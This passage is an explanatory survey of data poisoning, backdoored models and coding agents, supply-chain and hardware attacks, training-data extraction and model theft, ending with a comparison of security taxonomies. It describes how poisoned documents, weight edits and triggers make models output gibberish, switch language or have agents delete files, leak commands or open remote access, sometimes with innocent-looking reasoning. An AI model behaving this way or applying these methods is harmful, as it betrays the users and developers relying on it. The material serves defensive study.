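Propaganda campaigns already post the same message on many sites to reach human readers, and Graf and colleagues examined what would happen if the intended readers were crawlers. At their estimated success rate of 0.13%, placing 250 poisoned pages in the training set would take about

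250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 attempts

Attackers can get text into a training set by using scripts to post comments on web pages. In one study's sample, WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments. The researchers set up a private WordPress site with default settings, and their scripts could post there without logging in. To make this harder, site owners can require accounts and limit how fast people post. Developers can remove comments from the training data, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat new comments as suspect.

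A propaganda network that runs its own sites doesn't need to post in comment sections. If its pages survived text extraction and filtering as often as the commented pages did, about 4% would get through, so the network would need around 6,300 pages to get 250 through. This estimate is rough because the survival rates come from comments on other people's pages, and it assumes that a crawler visits the network's sites. Graf and colleagues suspect that languages with little text online are easier to saturate. They simulated such a campaign and did not measure the effect of any existing network.

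### Spoiling data in protest

In January 2026, a group called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the group says it wants to damage machine intelligence, which it describes as a threat to the human species. An insider told The Register that the group's members work for major US AI companies. Nobody yet knows how many site owners will take part or how easily developers can filter the material out.

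A Reddit forum on data poisoning, r/poison, also dates from January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups write falsehoods in the style of personal stories, which AI developers are keen to collect. They once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but that does not prove that they poisoned a training set, because the system may have fetched a page containing the claim.

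Poison Fountain wants to make models worse in general, which probably takes far more data than planting one specific behaviour. As Carlini and colleagues point out, large networks tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, while a tiny amount of carefully chosen data can cause a specific mistake. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines general damage as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model) − 1

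Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and ε is the share of training tokens (words and word fragments) that are poisoned. The damage scales as a power of ε, with an exponent that depends on the model and how long it has trained. If the damage depends on the share of poisoned tokens rather than their number, protesters have to produce more poison to do the same damage each time developers enlarge their datasets.

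### Why 250 documents can be enough

When an attacker wants to implant a single hidden behaviour, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share of the training data. The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained each configuration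 with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

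A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the standard datasets for the smallest and largest models, that is

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. The table shows how much more poisoned data the larger model would require under that assumption.

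| Model size | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to reach 0.0035% | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.0035% | 250 | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 | about 155,000 |

Larger models are easier to poison if the attack takes a fixed number of documents, because the attacker's task stays the same while the developer collects text from more places where someone could plant it. Large models would be protected if the attack took a fixed percentage of the training set, since few attackers could place 155,000 documents.

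One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean data. But model size can't fully explain the result, because the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models were about equally vulnerable when the researchers halved or doubled the clean data.

The researchers also resumed training a half-finished 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of these examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour, so an attacker does better by spreading the poisoned examples across batches.

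Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the German trigger needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Other settings did affect the number needed. With 1,000 examples, changing the size of the training steps moved it from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour under one training recipe, and other attacks may need more or fewer.

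### Does the poison survive later training?

The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, but users normally get a model that has since been fine-tuned to be helpful and safe. To imitate that stage, the researchers trained models with the German backdoor to answer in English even when the question was in German. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, this training directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted may not train against it.

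*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, cites the 2025 study as evidence that such poison survives fine-tuning, but that study's appendix reports the opposite. Its own experiments are better evidence that poison survives. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into command-line assistants using only clean data. The backdoor was supposed to make the assistant run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of characters.

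With the file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The successful poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix. When the documents showed sample conversations instead, the file path worked on only 3.2% of prompts.

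These experiments do not test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text. They suggest that 250 documents would be too few for this behaviour. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string triggered it on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. That is slightly more poisoned text than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish, but here the model had to learn a more complicated behaviour and retain it through three rounds of clean training.

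Graf and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried to influence models' opinions. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model chose the favoured company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

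The two studies' findings on model size also conflict. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' smallest model kept about 40% of the bias after fine-tuning and the two largest kept less than 15%, whereas Hu, Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different fine-tuning data, so it is unclear whether size makes a poisoned model safer or more dangerous.

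Graf and colleagues based their estimate of 192,000 attempts on the figure of 250 documents from the gibberish experiments. This probably makes commenting look easier than it is, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, while each gibberish document had 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false or biased claims.

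### False medical text

Medical misinformation needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to repeat it to anyone who asks. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical statements in training data for *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). Replacing as little as 0.001% of the data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to a summary by NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The poisoned models could still do well on common benchmarks, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, so a hospital that relied on test scores could miss the problem. That paper recommends checking a model's answers against databases of medical knowledge.

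The 0.001% figure is a share of the training data and does not show how the required amount changes with the size of the dataset. The largest model in the gibberish experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 2.6 million tokens, about six times what the gibberish backdoor took.

An attacker would also have to compete with accurate text on the same subject. According to the paper's supplement, most of the medical terms counted in The Pile, a public training set, are in research papers and abstracts from PubMed, which ordinary web users cannot edit. Common topics such as depression and strokes appear most often, and names of specific drugs are among the rarest terms. False claims about an obscure drug would therefore compete with fewer accurate passages, but this does not establish whether they would be easier to plant.

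### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In the 2025 experiments, adding clean data made little difference, but Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poison hardly worked until they added clean data. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pass on a habit through unrelated text to another model that started with the same weights. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. It never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

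Next, the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for people with other names, without the instruction to use German. The fine-tuned model now answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned someone else. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training was not the reason. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and there were none when all of them were.

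Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists show the model what to associate with German. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the request for numbers always appear together, so either could explain the habit, and training tends to link it to the request. Ordinary conversation contains no such request, so the habit does not show. The clean lists contain the request without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this as

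L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where L is how strongly the habit appears when someone uses the trigger, P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger.

With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the values used in the paper as an illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

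L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The formula also implies that an attack with too few poisoned examples will fail, no matter how much clean data accompanies them. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the habit appeared only with about 500 or more poisoned ones. However, the formula cannot explain other cases, such as a second model that learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data.

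The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labelled them all as 7, and trained a small image classifier on them along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. That rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set. When they instead added 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell to 6.2%.

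The clean data usually has to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. But a developer who buys one kind of data from several suppliers will often mix batches that look alike. Someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding clean data from another supplier. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that identifies the source, such as a supplier's own template, before mixing the batches, but have not tested whether this works. The experiments used only small models and did not include pretraining, so the effect may be weaker or absent in larger systems.

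## How are model files, code and hardware attacked, and what can be stolen?

An attacker who supplies a finished model, or part of the software or hardware that runs it, does not need to get data past the developer's filters.

### Model files that run code

A model's weights are only numbers, but for years developers usually saved them with pickle, a Python file format that can store almost any Python object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and an instruction can name a function for the loading program to call. Someone who edits the file can therefore add a call that starts another program. The weights may still load correctly, in which case the victim notices nothing.

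Safetensors, a file format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores a model's numbers without any instructions for the loader to execute. Each file also has a header listing each array's name, shape and number type. PyTorch, a widely used training library, still reads pickle files, which can contain such instructions, but recent versions by default block calls to functions that are not on an approved list.

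Some platforms also scan the models they host. Microsoft checks models on Azure AI Foundry for backdoors and for files that could run arbitrary code, but most organisations that deploy their own models on Microsoft's container service do not get those checks automatically.

Safer weight formats don't protect against malicious code supplied with a model. The weights are useless without a program that computes answers from them, and the publisher of a new kind of model often supplies that program too. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a scenario in which a company downloads such a model, fine-tunes it on private data on its own machines, and puts the result online. The company writes its own training scripts but has to run the publisher's code to load the model. Hidden logic in that code runs during ordinary fine-tuning,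 and the publisher later gets secrets from the private data by querying the public service, without having to break into the company's network.

### A backdoor without malicious code

A scanner can flag a pickle file that calls a function that isn't needed to load weights. It will miss a backdoor in the weights themselves, because the file then contains only numbers, just like a clean file.

| | Malicious pickle file | Malicious code shipped with a model | Backdoor in the weights |
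|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Loading instructions | A separate program file | The numbers |
| When it acts | On loading | On loading, in fine-tuning or in use | When the trigger appears |
| Does a numbers-only format stop it? | Yes | No | No |
| What may reveal it | A file scanner | A code review | Tests of behaviour, or comparison with the original weights |

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* urges defenders to test a model's behavior as well as scan its code. Such tests can easily miss malicious behavior that appears only in narrow circumstances. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher working alone trained coding models to add a potentially malicious change whenever they edited the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All of their kernel edits contained the change, and the models behaved normally on every other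 task the researcher tried. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor.

An attacker who can write to a model's weights file may be able to add a backdoor without training anything. Microsoft researchers built one called Lazarus by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units of a neural network. As Pogorelec reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), they chose neurons that rarely activate and changed them to detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. An attacker could get this access through a compromised account or storage system, so even a model the company built itself is at risk. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

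According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), advanced AI agents can spot such edits by examining the weights. Reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of them. This difference probably would not expose a backdoor like the one in the Linux experiment, because that backdoor came from training.

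AI News describes another Microsoft method for finding poisoned models, which requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies partly on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data. A model backdoored by editing its neurons by hand has no poisoned training data to memorise, so the two kinds of backdoor may need different checks.

### Coding agents that carry out the attacker's commands

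Unlike a backdoored chatbot, which can only write harmful text, a backdoored coding agent can act on the user's computer. A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in many steps, reading files and running commands. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's instructions, often with all of the user's permissions.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post from November, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on a detailed experiment with researchers at Northeastern University, which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Kerkoporta*. The attacker in the experiment fine-tunes an open model and publishes the checkpoint, but does not control who downloads it or which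 harness they use. The trigger is in something the agent reads while working, such as a file in a code repository.

The researchers attacked two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, that can run on ordinary hardware. They collected about 2,400 correct solutions to coding tasks from a larger Qwen model. To make each poisoned example, they inserted the trigger, a line of reasoning acknowledging the trigger, and a harmful command into one of these solutions. They paired each poisoned example with a clean version so that the model would respond to the trigger and not to the surrounding text.

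They give the poisoning rate relative to the clean solutions, so a rate of 50% means 1,200 poisoned examples. As a share of the whole training set, that is

1,200 / (2,400 + 1,200 + 1,200) = 25%

They tested three harmful actions, one for each security property: deleting the project's files (availability), leaking the commands that run on the machine (confidentiality), and opening the machine to remote control (integrity). The table shows each action's success rate, in per cent, when the agent encountered the trigger in five open-source repositories that were not part of its training.

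| Harmful action | 4 billion, 25% rate | 4 billion, 50% rate | 9 billion, 25% rate | 9 billion, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Leak commands | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Open remote access | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

Even at the lower rate, the attacks succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on tasks similar to the training data. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the harmful command; the highest average rate was 5%, for the larger model and the remote-access attack.

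These results are more informative about poisoned checkpoints than about poisoned datasets. At poisoning rates of 10% or less, the one attack the researchers tested never worked in the unfamiliar repositories, so an attacker who contributed only a small part of a fine-tuning dataset would probably have failed. The 0.1% rate that worked in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was a share of pretraining text, about 100 million tokens, and Syros and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies' rates directly.

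The backdoor also depended on the model's written reasoning. When the researchers left out the lines acknowledging the trigger and the command, the success rate for leaking commands in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Anyone who read the agent's reasoning could therefore have noticed the attack. This may not protect users for long, because in another study cited by Syros and colleagues, a poisoned model gave the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless.

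Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work. The researchers then gave them a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. The next table shows average percentage scores on two coding benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | After poisoning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
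| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The paper concludes that this extra training recovers most or all of the lost performance, which is fair for the smaller model. For the larger model, it is true only if you ignore the runs that timed out, which a user would notice. The smaller model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite does not show that the poisoned model is better than a clean one with the same training, because the clean model had no extra round. After the extra training, the backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time in the smaller model and 83.8% in the larger.

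The researchers built the poisoned examples for one harness, Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in two others, though less often. In Codex, which runs commands through a differently structured request, it succeeded 37.3% of the time with the smaller model and 63.0% with the larger. They could also restrict the attack to Claude Code by making it depend on one of that harness's tools. When they removed the tool or switched harness, the attack never succeeded. A buyer who tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor.

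Syros and colleagues recommend tracing where a model came from, testing it in the harness where it will run, isolating the agent in a sandbox, and giving it only the tools it needs. Microsoft's advice on Lazarus, as Pogorelec reports it, adds restricting outbound network traffic and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. Most of these measures limit the damage even if nobody finds the backdoor. Network restrictions could stop leaked commands from reaching the attacker, but they would not stop the agent from deleting files. Protecting the files requires having the agent work on a disposable copy of the project.

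### How a compromised library gets in

A training script uses a few libraries, which depend on others, and a package installer downloads them all from public repositories. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes several ways to exploit this. An attacker can publish a package under a name that people might type by mistake, take over a maintainer's account, or slip malicious code into an update of a legitimate package. A team that always installs the latest versions receives the bad update the next time it sets up its training environment. The team may never have heard of the malicious package, since the code can come through a dependency, as it did with LiteLLM.

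Code in a malicious package runs with the training job's permissions, which usually allow it to read the dataset, use the keys to the company's storage and write the finished weights. One such package could therefore steal data, change the order of the training examples or edit neurons, as in Lazarus. Teams can reduce the risk by pinning each library to a specific version, which keeps out new malicious releases but not a version that was already malicious when they chose it.

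Some attacks do not require the victim to install anything. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes malware that ran when a developer opened a contaminated project folder in a code editor or an AI programming tool. A developer who opened a stranger's project only to check whether it was safe could have triggered the malware.

Shared prompt templates carry a similar risk even when they contain no code. If an attacker adds hidden instructions to a popular template, those instructions reach every agent whose developer adopts it.

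### Changing weights through the hardware

A running model's weights are in the computer's memory, where they can change even if the file on disk stays the same. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium warned that attackers could sabotage a model by tampering with the machine that runs it. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) lists the layers that control a running model, including software, memory controllers, the processors used to manage the machine, and firmware (the built-in software that operates the hardware). The easiest target is the host computer, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

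Flipping a single bit of a model weight can change its value enormously or hardly at all. Computers often store a weight as 32 bits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006. A huge value will probably ruin the model's answers, which somebody would notice. To alter the model's behavior unnoticed, an attacker has to know which weights to change and by how much. Eclypsium's examples include making a model more likely to choose an unsafe software library or to weaken the checks on security certificates.

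These are descriptions of what an attacker could do, which are weaker evidence than an experiment with a measured success rate. Eclypsium also sells security products for this layer. However, its reasoning about defences is sound. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) points out that controls at higher levels become ineffective once an attacker has compromised the firmware, because they rely on the layers below them. Comparing the weights file with the original detects Lazarus, but it would not detect tampering that happened only in memory.

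### Getting training data out of a model

Attackers can also steal training data from a model without changing it. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, especially passages that appear many times. In a data extraction attack, the attacker prompts a model to produce a lot of text and searches it for memorised passages, which might include someone's phone number or a password.

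Most of the output is not memorised, so the attacker needs a way to pick out the passages that are. Membership inference does this by testing whether a particular record was in the training set. Wang and Luan, citing earlier work by Carlini and others, note that data extraction can be reduced to this test by generating candidates and checking each one.

A simple test uses the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. A low loss alone proves little, since any model predicts a common proverb well. The attacker therefore compares the target with a reference model trained on other data, and guesses that a text x was in the target's training set if

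L_reference(x) − L_target(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. If a patient's record has a loss of 5.0 under the reference model and 3.1 under the target, the gap of 1.9 suggests that the target has seen it. A proverb with a loss of 0.4 under both has no gap.

Even a fairly accurate test can give mostly false alarms. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training set, and the test flags 40% of those and 1% of the others:

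correct flags = 100 × 40% = 40

false flags = 9,900 × 1% = 99

Only 40 of the 139 flagged records (29%) were in the training set. The attack is more useful when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a record was included.

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record, so the harm comes from learning that it was used in training. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the data also learns their diagnosis. Developers can make both attacks harder by deleting secrets and repeated passages before training. They can also add random noise during training to limit how much the model depends on any one record, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

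### Two ways to copy a model

An attacker can also copy the model itself by asking it enough questions. Consider a spam filter that computes

score = w₁ × links + w₂ × words in capitals + b

The attacker sends an empty email and gets a score of −1, so b is −1. An email containing only one link scores 1, so w₁ is 2, and an email containing only one word in capitals scores −0.5, so w₂ is 0.5. The attacker has now copied the whole model with three queries. If the service returned only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker would need more queries to find where the answer changes.

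Large neural networks have far too many weights for this method. The attacker instead asks the model many questions and trains a substitute on its answers. The copy's weights will differ from the original's, and its answers may also differ on subjects the attacker never asked about. Training one model on another's output is also a normal development method called distillation, which Syros and colleagues used to get their 2,400 coding solutions. A developer therefore cannot easily tell a thief's queries from those of an ordinary heavy user.

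A model's reasoning is valuable to someone trying to copy the model because it shows the steps behind an answer, and some providers hide it from users. According to The Hacker News, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports recovering 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning from 6,708 publicly posted records of agents at work. The recovered reasoning could also expose private data of the users who posted the records.

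An employee, or an intruder with the right credentials, can instead steal the weights by copying them from storage, which gives them an exact duplicate without training anything. RAND, a US research organisation, examined how to prevent such theft in a 2024 report on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It found that avoiding serious security gaps is very difficult and takes a wide range of measures, with investment starting well before the models become more dangerous.

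Both routes leave the attacker with a model that does much the same work as the original and runs on the attacker's own machines, where the developer can't charge for or monitor its use. A copy also makes other attacks easier. Wang and Luan explain that a thief can use it to recover training data or craft inputs that fool the original.

Copying a model through queries and stealing its files require largely different defences. Against copying, a developer can limit how many queries each customer makes, watch for unusual patterns and return less detail with each answer. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but they cannot rule it out while customers still receive useful answers. They also don't protect the files, so the developer has to restrict who can read the weights, encrypt them in storage and control how much data can leave the machines that hold them.

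Large model files make that last measure more effective. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take about 22 hours over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second, and about 93 days at one megabit per second. Someone copying the model through queries needs only its answers, which are much smaller and have to be sent by the service anyway.

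## How do the main taxonomies classify these attacks?

Anyone who reports a tampered dataset or model has to say what kind of attack it was. Several organisations publish categories for this purpose, but they wrote them for different readers and sort attacks in different ways.

### Sorting by the attacker's goal

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote NIST's taxonomy for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Its index gives each attack an identifier. The index first separates predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and then groups attacks mainly by the property the attacker wants to break. These are its entries on poisoning:

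| Identifier | Name | Place in the index |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.011 | Model Poisoning | Availability (predictive) |
| NISTAML.012 | Clean-label Poisoning | Availability and integrity (predictive) |
| NISTAML.013 | Data Poisoning | Availability (both), integrity (generative) |
| NISTAML.021 | Clean-label Backdoor | Integrity (predictive) |
| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor Poisoning | Integrity (both), privacy (generative) |
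| NISTAML.024 | Targeted Poisoning | Integrity (both) |
| NISTAML.026 | Model Poisoning | Integrity (predictive) |
| NISTAML.051 | Model Poisoning | Supply chain (both) |

The NIST taxonomy lists Supply Chain Attacks (NISTAML.05) alongside attackers' goals, although a supply chain is a means of access rather than a goal. The only attack in that category is model poisoning, which is also listed elsewhere and so has three identifiers. Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise such overlaps for making the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use.

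In their survey *Wild Patterns* (2018), Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli described each attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They sorted known attacks by whether the attacker manipulates training or test data, and by whether the result violates integrity, availability or privacy. Cinà and colleagues extended this scheme in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. They divided poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, and noted whether the victim trains a model from scratch, fine-tunes an existing one or has someone else do the training. Vassilev and colleagues credit this framework with inspiring their own poisoning classes.

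Neither academic scheme has identifiers or a supply-chain category. Both help researchers compare attacks that have the same aim and assume the same access. They are less useful to an investigator who wants to know how the poisoned data entered the pipeline, because an expired domain and a dishonest labeller can produce the same kind of poisoning.

### Following the attacker step by step

Security staff who investigate intrusions need to know what the attacker did at each stage. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems similar to ATT&CK, its earlier catalogue of ordinary intrusions. In ATLAS, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as Initial Access (AML.TA0004) or Exfiltration (AML.TA0010), and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also contains case studies, which break down a real attack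 or a researchers' demonstration into the techniques used.

Version 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS has 16 tactics, and 14 of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model.

Several techniques concern poisoning and supply chains:

- MITRE's *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020) covers changes to data or labels, whether the attacker makes them through a supplier or after breaking in.
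- MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019) and MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* (AML.T0058) cover an attacker who puts the result where others will download it.
- MITRE's *Poison AI Model* (AML.T0018.000) covers harmful changes to a model's weights, including direct edits and training on poisoned data.
- MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* (AML.T0010) covers hardware, data, software and models that give an attacker a way into the victim's system. Its sub-entry on data, AML.T0010.002, includes tampering by way of an outside labelling service, according to MITRE's *Data*.

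An attack through an expired domain uses several ATLAS techniques in turn. Buying the domain falls under Domains (AML.T0008.002), which also appears in the copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information. Replacing the pictures falls under Poison Training Data. When a developer downloads the replaced pictures, the attack becomes a supply chain compromise.

Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has also had a maturity level (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS, lists Poison Training Data as realized, but the level applies to the technique as a whole, so this does not show that anyone has carried out a real attack through an expired domain.

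### Listing weaknesses and mapping relationships

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by an international software security organisation, lists ten kinds of weakness in applications built on language models. Developers can use it to decide what to check first. The most relevant entries in the 2025 version are LLM03, Supply Chain, and LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning. Kiribuchi and colleagues find the list clear and practical, but note that it gives little detail about attackers' methods and may not suit other kinds of AI.

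The European standards body ETSI instead sets out a shared vocabulary for threat analysts and standards writers in TS 104 050, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025). The specification has no identifiers for individual attacks. It describes data poisoning as a form of information corruption, which belongs to the broader class of manipulation.

A taxonomy records only that one thing is a kind of another, while an ontology also records how different kinds of things are related. In ETSI's model, a threat agent exploits a weakness to enact a threat against an asset, which may lead to an unwanted incident. If someone poisons a dataset through an expired domain, the domain's new owner is the threat agent, the dataset is the asset, and the missing file check is the weakness. Analysts can also use these relationships to describe an attack with several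 steps. In ETSI's example, an attacker must pose as an authorised party before corrupting data, much as the new owner of a domain takes the place of the old one.

ETSI also distinguishes attacks by whether the attacker wants the model to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. Poisoning belongs under "learn". ETSI has no separate supply-chain category, but it advises analysts to check the origins of models as well as data and software.

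The specification's scope is unusually wide because it includes attacks carried out with AI. In one of its examples, criminals used software to imitate a voice and persuaded an employee to transfer $240,000. Bieringer and colleagues would exclude that case from their incident scheme, since nobody attacked an AI system.

### Three attacks under six schemes

Three examples show how much the labels vary:

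- **Expired domain:** someone buys a lapsed domain on a public list of training images and replaces the pictures so that models trained on them will mislabel one chosen photo.
- **Backdoored checkpoint:** someone fine-tunes a coding model to run a harmful command when it sees a trigger, then uploads the weights to a public hub.
- **Compromised library:** a library that a company uses in training copies the company's private training data to an attacker's server.

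The table gives the closest entries in each scheme.

| Scheme | Expired domain | Backdoored checkpoint | Compromised library |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Targeted Poisoning (NISTAML.024) | Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023); Model Poisoning (NISTAML.051) | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Domains (AML.T0008.002); Poison Training Data (AML.T0020); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000); Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (AML.T0010.001); Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) |
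| OWASP | None for an image classifier; otherwise LLM03 or LLM04 | Supply Chain (LLM03) or Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) | Supply Chain (LLM03) |
| ETSI | Learn; information corruption | Learn; information corruption | Interception; perhaps "reveal" |
| Biggio and Roli | Training data, integrity | Training data, integrity | None |
| Cinà and colleagues | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor poisoning | None |

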